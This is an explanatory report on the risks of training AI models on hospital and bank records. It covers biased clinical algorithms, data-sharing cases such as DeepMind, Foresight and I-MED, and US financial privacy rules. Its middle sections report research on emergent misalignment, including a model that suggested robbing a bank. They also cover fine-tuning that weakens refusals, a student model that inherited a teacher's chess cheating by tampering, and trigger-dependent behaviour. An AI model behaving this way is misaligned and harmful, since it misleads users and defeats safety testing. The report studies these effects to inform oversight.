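In October 2019, Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan published a study in *Science* of a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care and used it as a measure of need. According to the abstract, health systems spent less on Black patients' care, so the algorithm underestimated their need, and they were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

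Suppose two patients both have diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. One sees specialists regularly, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other can't get time off work for appointments, and his care costs $7,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank her as needier, and if the program has one place left, she will get it.

The developers had left race out of the model's inputs to avoid bias, according to *AI pitfalls and what not to do*. An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem, since the model predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. The bias came from the choice to predict costs. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mix of cost and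 chronic illness, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

The original researchers warned that they had studied one algorithm at one academic medical center. The manufacturer's national data partly addresses that concern. The more recent *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* suggests that a hospital could check for the same fault with a small sample of patients. It used claims data on 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, with equal numbers of Black and white patients. The researchers compared three things a model could predict (total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions) and found that the sample was large enough to identify the least biased.

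A language model fine-tuned on clinical notes has a similar problem, because it learns to predict what doctors wrote, which may differ from what patients needed. Adam and colleagues (2022), cited in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025), reported that clinical notes differ detectably by the patient's race and that these differences change models' recommendations.

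Removing identifiers would not have prevented the biased score, because it needed neither names nor race. Safe Harbor lets a hospital keep race and language in its records, and deleting them as an extra precaution makes this kind of bias harder to find because nobody can compare the groups. A purpose clause would not have helped either, since any hospital would approve of finding patients who need more care.

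An ethics committee could have caught the problem by checking whether the prediction target was an appropriate proxy for patients' needs, a question included in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*. But *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that ethics and compliance teams may not have known enough about fairness measures to audit the algorithm. Of the experiments here, this one applies best to real partnerships because it examined real records and a product that hospitals were using.

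### Bad advice in one field, bad behavior in others

Fine-tuning can also change a model's answers to questions that its new data doesn't cover. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the effect did not appear when Betley's team trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes.

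Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the headline rate of 20% misaligned answers comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected for their interesting results. On the 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, moved the experiment closer to the work of hospitals and banks. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and personal finance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Models trained on the wrong answers became broadly misaligned, slightly more so when the errors were subtle. One model, trained on bad car-maintenance advice, suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. In health, making a quarter of the training answers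 subtly wrong was enough to cause misalignment.

Later experiments found large effects in other models:

- Risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0.0% to 40.7% in Llama-3.3-70B, according to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026).
- *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured rates of 26.8% after medical training, 34.5% after financial training and 27.3% after sports training, on questions outside those fields.
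- Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models. Insecure code consistently misaligned only two of them, both with more than 200 billion weights, but reckless medical advice misaligned all 12. Some of that difference arises because their test asks about harm and safety, which bad medical advice already concerns.

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that developers can avoid the problem by stopping training earlier. In 71% of the cases where insecure code caused misalignment, an earlier checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the task and was still aligned. With medical advice, no checkpoint met both conditions.

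Researchers disagree about why this happens. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o, which they call a "toxic persona", that grows stronger after training on bad advice and produces malicious answers when they amplify it artificially. They think the model learned many kinds of character from its pretraining text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the unpleasant ones. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject this explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They found that the closer a question was to the training data in the model's internal representation, the worse the answer tended to be (an average correlation of −0.73). If they are right, a hospital should focus its tests on questions close to medicine, whereas a toxic persona could affect answers on any topic.

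Most of these experiments used bad advice written by other models, and results with text written by people conflict. Wang and colleagues trained models on flawed human answers and code, and found misalignment below 1% once they excluded models that had become incoherent. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum, and found that the most down-voted answers caused broad misalignment. The most up-voted answers also caused it, to a lesser degree, which suggests that some of the effect comes from fine-tuning itself and not from bad content.

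De-identification would not help here, because the harmful part of a wrong answer is the advice, which remains after identifying details are removed. A purpose clause would not stop the training, but if it limited the finished model to drafting notes, users would have fewer chances to ask it about money or revenge. An ethics committee does not normally check whether the doctors' advice was sound.

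Cleaning the data can also be unreliable. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), removing 20% of the bad examples lowered the rate of misalignment by five percentage points or raised it by ten, depending on which examples the researchers removed. Adding ordinary conversations worked better in *Activation Oracles* (2025). With a half-and-half mix, only one of six models was significantly misaligned, a model trained on risky financial advice.

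Ordinary hospital notes are very different from a dataset in which a quarter of the answers are deliberately wrong, so the hypothetical deal would probably not produce a malicious model. A bank's sales calls from a period when its staff were pushing unsuitable products would be closer to the data in the experiments with risky financial advice. None of these studies used such records.

### Harmless data that weakens refusals

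Before releasing a general model, developers usually train it to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning can undo some of this training even when the new data contains nothing objectionable. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on two general collections of instructions and answers, leaving out every question related to safety. When given 440 unsafe requests, every fine-tuned model complied substantially more often than the original.

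The researchers also fine-tuned one model on its own answers to the same questions, and its safety declined much less. This suggests that unfamiliar content or formatting causes most of the decline, and a hospital's notes would be unfamiliar to most general models.

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) note in *SafeTune* that fine-tuning on ordinary medical, legal or coding data can also weaken a model's refusals, even without any harmful examples. They work at Lexsi Labs, a company that publishes software for repairing this damage.

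Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, measured how much trustworthiness small models lost when trained on public healthcare, legal and financial datasets, and found the loss modest. Among the safety-trained models, compliance with 200 harmful requests rose by 3.3 percentage points on average, and by 10.3 points in the worst case, a Google model trained on healthcare data.

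Adapting a general model for medicine does not always make it less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were built from. Three medical families, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, were less safe than their general models, but UltraMedical was consistently safer. The study recommends mandatory safety tests for every medical model.

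In the invented deal, a subscribing hospital's employee might ask the model to reword a note so that a dosing error disappears. The fine-tuned model might comply where the general model would have refused. No lawyer or committee could predict this from reading the hospital's notes, because the notes would contain nothing wrong. Software that screens training data for harmful content has the same difficulty, according to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), which cites earlier findings that 100 harmless examples can severely degrade a model's safety. Training on hospital or bank data would probably weaken safety too, since quite different datasets have done so. The effect could be anywhere from negligible to severe, so a developer would have to measure it.

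### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often use one model's output to train another, as the invented developer could do with artificial notes that contain no patient's details.

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that this can pass on more than the text contains. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as cats.
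2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Software discards any output that contains anything except numbers and the separators between them.
4. A "student" model trains on the remaining numbers, without ever receiving the instruction about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favorite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning, and found it only when teacher and student came from the same base model. For example, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Their explanation is that training a student to match the outputs of a teacher with the same starting weights pulls the student's weights in the teacher's direction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

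Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since found that a shared origin isn't strictly necessary, but that the effect is usually faint without one. They worked with models of 160 million weights, tiny by current standards, and counted a transfer when a student preferred the animal more than every comparison model did. When teacher and student were the same model, this happened in 97% of runs, and the preference rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had read their pretraining data in a different order, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median rise of 0.8 points.

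More consequential traits can also pass from a teacher model to a student model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on numbers the teacher generated answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and 0.0% of those with men's. In another test, the teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. After training on its numbers, the student attempted to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

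Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their tests, it largely vanished when the model's standing instructions differed between training and use. It also vanished when they retrained all the weights instead of using LoRA, which uses less computation because it trains only a small add-on. Tang and colleagues, however, found the effect after full retraining in one small model.

Removing identifiers from artificial notes would not block the transfer, which occurred even through a filter that lets through only numbers and is far stricter than any de-identification software. A purpose clause or an ethics review would not block it either, because artificial notes describe no real patient and look harmless.

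Even so, this is the least certain of the dangers for hospitals and banks. Notes that doctors write themselves don't come from a teacher model, and none of these studies tested whether a clinical habit such as late referral can pass this way. The risk is more plausible when a hospital uses software to draft its notes and that software shares a base model with the developer's model, or when a developer trains a fresh copy of its general model on artificial notes generated by the old one.

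### Making behavior a condition of the agreement

All of these effects appear in the finished model, so an agreement that governs only the records will miss them. It can make release depend on tests instead:

> Before releasing a Derived Model, and again after any further training, Developer shall run the tests in Schedule B on that model and on the general model it came from. Developer shall send Hospital all results, including results broken down by patients' race, sex, age and preferred language, and shall not release a model that does not meet the limits in Schedule B. Hospital's auditor may repeat the tests and examine the weights and training data. Developer shall give Hospital 30 days' notice of any further training.

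The schedule would need to test the model on clinical cases, harmful requests, and ordinary questions outside medicine. The comparison with the general model shows what changed, but not why. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) recommends also comparing the model with one fine-tuned on matching harmless data, and separately measuring whether the model has simply become less capable.

The schedule must also specify the test procedure. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the same data several times, changing only the random numbers used in training, and its rate of compliance with unsafe requests ranged from 73% to 82%. If the limit were 75%, a developer could retrain the model until a version passed by chance. The agreement should therefore require results for every version the developer trained, and repeated tests of the one it releases. Scoring can also be inaccurate. Paramkusham's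 software looked for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" and at first missed refusals typed with a curly apostrophe, which made one model seem several times more compliant than it was.

The parties must choose their own measure for the subgroup results because, according to *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, there is no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking deployed hospital models for bias. If they compare referrals by language, for example, they should compare patients who are equally ill, judging illness by test results where possible because a diagnosis may have come late.

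An auditor needs the weights because testing with prompts can miss early signs. Wang and colleagues detected the toxic persona growing stronger when only 5% of the training data was bad, while their test questions still revealed no misalignment. Even an auditor with the weights might miss behavior that depends on a trigger. For example, a tester who used only men's names would have found nothing unusual about the model that answered women in French.

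Notice of retraining matters because a small update can make a model much safer or much less safe. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned model with about 120 examples of secure code, and a similar number of harmless examples can degrade a safe model. Test results therefore apply only to the version tested, and the company that bought the hypothetical model could not have relied on the old results after fine-tuning it for insurers.

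If customers can reach a note-drafting model only through a form that accepts clinical notes, its developer could reasonably run a shorter set of tests that leaves out questions about bank robbery. Selling the weights should require the full set, because buyers could then use the model without the form.

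## Cases from hospitals

Courts and regulators have examined a few partnerships between hospitals and AI developers. They mostly asked whether the hospital had shared its records lawfully, and focused much less on what the developer built.

### Royal Free and DeepMind

In 2015 the Royal Free, an NHS trust that runs hospitals in London, began sending identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, an AI company that Google owns. DeepMind used them to test Streams, an app that alerts doctors when blood results suggest a sudden kidney injury. Streams applied a standard NHS formula and used no machine learning, so the deal produced no trained model. A developer training one would have needed much the same access.

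The trust relied on an information-sharing agreement with the company and did not ask the patients. It argued that Streams was part of their care, and British doctors may share records for care without asking each time. The National Data Guardian rejected that argument because DeepMind had received the records to test an app, not to treat anyone.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, ruled in July 2017 that the trust had broken data protection law. It found that patients would not have expected this use of their records and that the trust had told them too little about it. The ICO also doubted that a test of one app needed 1.6 million records. It did not fine the trust but required it to sign an undertaking to establish a proper legal basis, assess the effect on privacy and commission an audit. The audit concluded in 2018 that the trust's use of Streams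 was lawful.

The ICO ruled against the hospital, not the company, because the hospital was responsible for the records. A patient later sued Google on behalf of all 1.6 million people. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim in December 2024 because he could not show that every one of them had a valid case.

### The University of Chicago and Google

The University of Chicago's medical center gave Google the records of adult patients it had treated between 2010 and mid-2016. Its staff had removed names and most other identifiers, but the records still included dates of care and free-text notes. The dates alone kept the records from meeting Safe Harbor, but the hospital could share them as a limited data set under a data use agreement.

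In the December 2016 agreement, Google promised to use the records only for research and not to identify anyone. Unlike the templates that universities publish, this agreement covered trained models, giving the university a perpetual license to use the models and their predictions for its own non-commercial research. Such a license lets a hospital run a model but does not let it stop the developer from building on the model elsewhere. Google's researchers reported in 2018 that their models predicted deaths, readmissions and long stays better than the hospitals' existing scores.

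Matt Dinerstein, a patient there in 2015, sued both parties in 2019. He argued that Google could identify him by combining the dates and notes with the location data it holds on its users. He also argued that the license amounted to payment for the records, and that the hospital had promised patients not to sell them without permission.

A federal judge dismissed the case in 2020, partly because Dinerstein had not shown an economic loss. In July 2023 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, also ruled against him, but because he had no standing to sue. He had not alleged that Google had identified him or tried to, and the judges thought the risk of it doing so in future was too speculative. Even a broken promise would not have given him standing without some concrete harm. The appeals court therefore never decided whether the agreement was a sale or whether it complied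 with HIPAA.

The ruling makes sense as a rule about who may sue, but it leaves patients needing evidence that they can demand only after a judge lets their case proceed. Evidence that Google had tried to identify Dinerstein could only have been in Google's own systems. Google's promise not to identify anyone also helped the defendants, although no patient could check whether Google had kept it.

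### I-MED and Harrison.ai

I-MED, Australia's largest radiology company, shared scans with Annalise.ai, its joint venture with the AI company Harrison.ai. Between 2020 and 2022 it gave Annalise.ai fewer than 30 million studies, each of which could contain several images, along with the radiologists' reports. Annalise.ai used this data to train software that finds abnormalities in scans. The patients were not asked, and the arrangement attracted little notice until the news site Crikey reported on it in September 2024.

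I-MED relied on de-identification backed by a contract. Its software searched for text in the records and removed identifying details, including words at the edges of images. It replaced patient numbers with scrambled codes, moved dates by random amounts and grouped unusual values. Under the contract, Annalise.ai could not try to identify patients or publish the data, and it had to tell I-MED if it received anything identifiable. De-identification failed in a very small number of cases.

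The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner closed its inquiries in August 2025. It accepted that I-MED had de-identified the records well enough that they were no longer personal information under Australia's Privacy Act, so I-MED had not needed the patients' consent to share them. This is the clearest example of a regulator approving a partnership like the hypothetical deal. I-MED went further than Safe Harbor requires: besides removing identifiers, it altered dates, grouped values and banned re-identification.

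The finding came from preliminary inquiries, not a full investigation. It concerned the records I-MED sent out rather than whether the trained software had memorized any of them. Software that reports medical findings is less likely to reveal a memorized record than an image generator is, because a user sees only a list such as "fracture, left rib".

### Foresight, a model of a whole country

Foresight is the best-documented case of a dispute over whether training a model fell within the purpose for which an institution had collected its data, although it was not a commercial deal. University researchers trained it with public funding, and no company received the records or the model.

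An early version was much smaller. *Foresight* (2022) describes a model that learned from coded records and the text of clinical notes. Five clinicians tested it using simulated patients. According to *UK AI 2025* (2025), a set of slides from a researcher on the project, the model was trained on data from 1.5 million patients at King's College Hospital in London.

Researchers at University College London and King's College London then trained a national version. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, they used de-identified records of about 57 million people. These contained more than 10 billion events from November 2018 to December 2023, or roughly 175 per person. The events were of over 40,000 types, such as diagnoses, admissions, vaccinations and prescriptions. The model predicts a patient's next event from the earlier ones, as a language model predicts the next word.

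The researchers worked under a data sharing agreement between NHS England and a consortium of researchers. They trained the model in NHS England's secure data environment, and the model stayed there. NHS England makes each user accept terms that repeat the obligations in the agreement their organization has signed. Amazon Web Services and Databricks, an American software company, supplied the computing power, but NHS England says they never had access to the data, the model or its outputs.

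UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* presented Foresight to the public in May 2025. According to the announcement, the model might find people at high risk early enough to treat them, reveal inequalities in care, and help the NHS plan. The researchers wanted to add doctors' notes, blood tests and scans later. Near the end, the centre mentioned that the model was "currently restricted to Covid-related research".

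### The family doctors object

That restriction came from a promise the NHS had made when it began collecting coded records from general practitioners (GPs), the family doctors who hold most patients' lifelong medical histories, early in the pandemic. It had promised to use the records only for Covid purposes.

In June 2025 a joint committee of the British Medical Association, which represents doctors, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) said nobody had told it that researchers were training an AI model on those records. The committee asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the ICO. Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the college, said GPs are legally responsible for their patients' data and need to be sure that nobody uses it "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). In Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*, David Wrigley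 of the association said it was unclear whether NHS England had followed the correct processes.

NHS England agreed to pause the AI project to predict health outcomes while its data protection officer reviewed it. In its defense, NHS England told Digital Health News (*AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025) that a GP advisory group had reviewed the data sharing agreement, that only approved researchers could work in the environment, and that NHS staff checked all results before the results left it.

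The campaign group medConfidential complained about Foresight to the ICO and the National Data Guardian on July 6. Its complaint, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), is mainly about who approved the project. Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a charity that promotes research on health data, runs the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre. In 2020 that centre obtained an agreement for research on Covid and heart disease. It then approved more than 100 separate projects under that one agreement, including Foresight, which began in 2023.

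This explains how NHS England and the GPs could both have been telling the truth. The GP advisory group discussed the umbrella application in June 2020 and July 2021, according to the minutes that medConfidential cites, but it could not have discussed Foresight, which did not yet exist. The later minutes that medConfidential searched do not mention the model, and NHS England's public register of data uses had only the 2020 entry for the umbrella application.

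NHS England's actions suggest that it saw a problem with the process. According to the minutes from June 2025, it suspended Foresight and separately ended the approval route that the project had used. All new projects would go to its independent Advisory Group for Data. That group examined the pending projects that HDR UK had already approved and did not support most of them.

medConfidential also disputed the claim that researchers had "stripped away" personal information. NHS England replaces names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers with a code, so the records are pseudonymized, and the rest of a patient's history stays linked. The complaint gives the example of a woman who has had three children. The dates on which she gave birth remain in her record and almost certainly single her out. The arithmetic supports this, since even the five years of records used for Foresight allow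 hundreds of millions of combinations of three birth dates, far more than the number of women in England. Anyone who knew those dates could find the rest of her history. But they would first have to be an approved researcher working inside the environment, and willing to break its rules.

The group similarly objected that nobody had worked out how to show that the model's several gigabytes of weights contained no personal data. DESIblitz, a British news site, reported that the researchers had yet to test whether Foresight had memorized any training data. It also reported that NHS England thought data protection rules did not apply because the records were de-identified. A test would have been useful whether or not the rules applied, and the secure environment was a good place to run one.

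### The outcome, and the preprint of August 2026

The ICO's conclusions are known mainly through medConfidential, the group that complained. The ICO's public log for September 2025 includes *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), a request for its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, which it answered only in part. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* reports that HDR UK told the ICO that NHS England had made all the decisions about access. The ICO accepted this, so NHS England was the controller and the complaint against HDR UK no longer applied. The ICO also accepted that the project had been for Covid purposes. According to medConfidential, it did so because NHS England had taken HDR UK's word for it.

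In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint, a paper not yet reviewed by other scientists. They wrote that before the pause they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full training data, and had measured how accurately the model predicted "direct and indirect COVID-19 outcomes" for test patients. They had not asked for permission to export the accuracy figures, so the preprint describes how the model works without giving its results. They concluded that realizing the model's potential would require "transparent governance" and rigorous evaluation in real clinics.

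medConfidential argues that the preprint undermines what HDR UK told the ICO. It says that people seeking access to the data should first contact HDR UK's data science centre, and that a senior HDR UK researcher "coordinated approvals". Neither detail proves much, since someone can collect applications and pass them on without deciding them. A better piece of evidence is a 2023 document from the centre that the 2025 complaint quotes. It states that the centre's own board "decides whether each project is approved, approved with conditions, or not approved". It is hard to reconcile this with the claim that HDR UK made no decisions.

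The group's other main criticism is that the publicity had no evidence to support it. NHS England's case study claimed that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits" when no checked results had left the environment. The criticism is fair for the word "demonstrates", but weaker for the May 2025 announcement, which mostly described what the model could do one day.

medConfidential writes angrily about the people involved, and the other side's case deserves a hearing. The researchers were trying to build something that might help the NHS respond to the next pandemic. They used a secure environment, involved members of the public, and did not take the data or the model out. NHS England was able to stop the project within days of a complaint, which the hypothetical hospital could never have done after its developer's model was sold. On medConfidential's account, though, HDR UK never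 asked the Advisory Group for Data to consider Foresight after the pause, as it did with its other projects. Later in 2026 the group described the project as still paused.

### Was it Covid research?

If the project was Covid research, the GP data was available for it. The researchers' best argument is that a new virus can affect any organ, so a model meant to help in the next pandemic has to cover all of them. Covid also harmed people who never caught it, such as patients who had heart attacks after clinics postponed their appointments. Testing the model on other diseases could show whether it was reliable.

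The evidence on the other side comes mostly from the researchers themselves. Chris Tomlinson, who led the project, told The Independent that the team was also testing whether the model could predict hospitalization or death within a year, and "the onset of over 1,000 different conditions". The slides in *UK AI 2025* list preventive care, planning hospital services and simulated clinical trials as potential uses. If "Covid research" covers all of that, it is hard to think of any medical research it would exclude. GPs who agreed to an emergency data collection in 2020 could not have foreseen these uses.

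In an ordinary study, staff can enforce a purpose by choosing which columns of data to share. Someone studying heart inflammation after vaccination needs vaccination dates, a few diagnoses and perhaps age and sex. Foresight was harder to restrict, partly because it learned to predict more than 40,000 kinds of event at once. It uses the same weights to predict Covid admissions and diabetes, so nobody can separate out a Covid-only part. Once the model exists, the purpose has to be enforced when someone uses it, by controlling who may query it and about what. NHS England could do that because it held the weights.

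The purpose also determined whether patients' objections counted, because the NHS did not apply England's research opt-out to pandemic projects. medConfidential considers this exception legitimate for genuine pandemic work. If Foresight was a general medical model, however, the exception does not justify overriding the choices of patients who had opted out.

The Advisory Group for Data seems to have drawn a lesson from this. When it reviewed HDR UK's other projects, it advised NHS England to make sure that each application was transparent about "any creation of data models". A similar clause would be sensible in commercial agreements, since a reviewer who reads "analysis of Covid outcomes" may not realize that the analysis will produce a model.

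Governments can also change the permitted uses of data after it has been collected. In 2026 the health secretary signed a direction that allows reuse of the pandemic GP data, initially for research cohorts whose members had consented to take part. One of these is UK Biobank, which has half a million volunteers. medConfidential says that many GPs' websites still carry the promise that the data is only for the pandemic.

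UK Biobank's recent troubles show why it matters where data is held. It told the public that researchers worked in a secure environment, but they could download the data from it. Researchers posted volunteers' hospital records online, and Guardian journalists re-identified people in them. In April 2026 some of the data was offered for sale on Chinese shopping sites, and UK Biobank referred itself to the ICO. Foresight's purpose is disputed, but its 57 million records did not end up online.

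### Staff who went around the rules

In the cases above, an institution chose to share its records or let researchers use them. Staff can also put records into AI systems without any agreement. *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* (Stempniak, 2026) reports that Weill Cornell Medicine, a medical school in New York, discovered on September 6, 2026 that people had entered radiology records from NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital into machine learning tools. They did this without the patients' permission and against the school's privacy policies.

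The records contained medical record numbers, scan numbers, dates, doctors' names, diagnoses and treatment plans, but no patient names, addresses or phone numbers. Record numbers and dates are both on the Safe Harbor list, and anyone with access to the hospital's system could use a record number to find the patient. A researcher might well consider such a file de-identified because it had no patient names.

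Weill Cornell suspended the research, asked for the deletion of all the data involved and gave staff more training. It found no evidence of misuse. It published its notice on November 5, 60 days after the discovery, the longest HIPAA allows a hospital to wait before telling patients about a breach. Stempniak reports no decision by a regulator. If any of the tools had trained on the records, a hospital without a contract would have little basis for demanding that the vendor also delete the model.

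Monument Health, which runs hospitals and clinics in South Dakota and Wyoming, had a similar problem with OpenEvidence, a tool that answers doctors' medical questions by searching published research. ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026) reports that a doctor had entered information from more than 100 patient records to get help with clinical decisions. Monument blocked the tool, and its chief information officer, Patrick Woodard, then faced objections from people who wanted it back.

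A doctor who opens an account alone usually has no authority to sign the business associate agreement that HIPAA requires. The doctor probably opened it to treat patients well, without meaning to contribute training data. Blocking the tool protects the records but takes away something doctors find useful. A study in JAMA counted 271 million questions to OpenEvidence from 952,008 American clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026, an average of about 285 each. Doctors who lose a tool they use that often may switch to one on their phones, where the hospital can't see what they type. Other hospitals have built such tools into their own record systems, which gives them a contract with the vendor and some control over the data it receives.

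### The cases nobody hears about

These cases are a poor guide to partnerships in general because of how they became public. Journalists exposed the DeepMind and I-MED arrangements. Google and the Foresight researchers publicized their own projects, and critics responded. Weill Cornell and Monument Health discovered their incidents because someone checked. A deal to license hospital notes is much less likely to attract a complaint if neither the hospital nor the developer announces it.

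Most successful deals are also missing from these cases, because nobody sues or writes to a regulator if a developer uses records only as agreed and deletes the model when the contract ends. I-MED appears only because the regulator investigated a news story and found that the company had done well. These cases therefore don't show how often partnerships fail.

Some harms would be nearly impossible to report. If a patient's referral came late because a model had learned another hospital's habits, the patient would see only a long wait and would have no reason to connect it with a data agreement signed in a different state. None of the decisions above depended on a test of a model's behavior, so the lack of findings about such harms is not evidence that the models treated everyone fairly.

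A public register of every project that trains on patient records would make these projects easier to count, because it would include those that caused no scandal as well as those that did. NHS England already has a register of data uses. To serve this purpose, it would have needed an entry for Foresight, rather than only a line from 2020 about Covid and heart disease.

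## Cases from finance and business software

When an American bank shares customers' records with an AI developer, its main federal obligations come from the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which requires financial institutions to explain their privacy practices and let customers refuse some kinds of sharing. The bank has no equivalent of HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers to remove, and it usually has no ethics committee to consult, because research it pays for itself falls outside the Common Rule.

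### What a bank may share

For most banks and lenders, the detailed requirements are in eCFR's *Privacy of Consumer Financial Information (Regulation P)*. The regulation protects what customers put on a loan application, their balances and card purchases, and even the fact that they are customers. It covers only products that people use for personal, family or household purposes. If a beekeeper has a personal account and a separate account for her honey business, the regulation protects only the records of the personal account.

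Its standard for de-identification is much looser than Safe Harbor. It does not protect information that "does not identify a consumer", such as "blind data" without personal identifiers like names, addresses or account numbers. The data can still include exact dates and shops. A bank that follows one of the regulation's examples complies with the regulation, to the extent that the example applies. The card records in de Montjoye and colleagues' study, where a few purchases singled out most customers, would probably meet this standard. A regulator could reply that a sequence of purchases does identify a consumer if the recipient can match it to a name, but the wording of the example would support the bank.

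If the records identify people, the bank must generally notify its customers and let them opt out before it gives the records to an unaffiliated company. Customers who ignore the notice have in effect agreed. The bank does not have to offer an opt-out when it shares records to process a payment, prevent fraud or do what the customer asked.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1016.11 Limits on redisclosure and reuse of information* bases a recipient's rights to use and share records on how it got them. A company that receives a customer list to process accounts may use it only for that work, not for its own marketing. A company that obtains the same list outside the exceptions for processing, fraud and consent may use it for its own purposes, but may pass it on only to someone the bank could lawfully have given it to under the bank's privacy policy and its customers' opt-outs.

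Oddly, a developer that buys a bank's customer records can have more freedom to train AI on them than a vendor that handles them for the bank. A vendor that screens a bank's payments for fraud has a strong argument that it may use them to train a fraud model for that bank, but a weaker argument that it may use the same identifiable payments to build a product for retailers. A developer that bought the records of customers who had not opted out could train either model, unless its contract with the bank forbade it.

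Regulation P's limits are stronger than HIPAA's in one respect, because they apply directly to companies outside finance that receive protected information from a bank. Under HIPAA, a software company that breaks its promises about a limited data set has broken only a contract.

The regulation also protects any "list, description, or other grouping of consumers" that a company derives from private financial information. If a model picks out the customers most likely to miss a payment, the resulting list is protected, even if it contains only names and addresses. The model's weights are harder to classify. They encode patterns from millions of people, and would probably count as a description of consumers only if someone could extract a particular customer's details from them.

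Banks also answer to their supervisors for the vendors they hire. The supervisors have proposed new guidance on managing these vendors, and in November 2026 they gave the public another month to comment, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Extend Comment Window for Bank Partner Guidance* (2026).

### An open banking rule on hold

Customers can also send their records out of the bank themselves, for example by connecting a budgeting app whose developer then collects their transactions. In October 2024 the CFPB finalized a rule on this practice, known as open banking. The rule's limits on secondary use would fit AI training fairly well.

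Under the CFPB's *§ 1033.421 Third party obligations*, an app developer may collect, use and keep only the data reasonably necessary to provide the product the customer asked for. Targeted advertising, cross-selling and selling the data do not count as part of any other product. Each customer authorization lasts at most a year. Before passing data to another company, the developer must bind that company by contract to most of the same duties.

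The rule does not mention models, but it permits uses that are reasonably necessary "to improve the product or service the consumer requested". If a customer asked for a budgeting app, training a model to sort her purchases into rent, food and travel would seem to qualify, but training one to predict loan defaults and selling it to lenders would not. The developer could ask her separately for permission to do that. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Section 1033 Rule on Personal Financial Data Rights* (2024), a law firm's summary, describes the rule as effectively barring advertising, cross-selling and data sales unless the consumer authorizes them separately. But National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Finalizes New Rule Expanding Consumer Financial Data Privacy Rights* quotes a release in which the CFPB stressed that the rule "does not prohibit any particular uses of data".

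If the customer withdraws her permission, the developer must stop using and keeping her data unless it still needs the data to provide the product. This requirement would cover the stored transactions. A model already trained on them is in the same position as the hypothetical hospital's weights after the notes are deleted.

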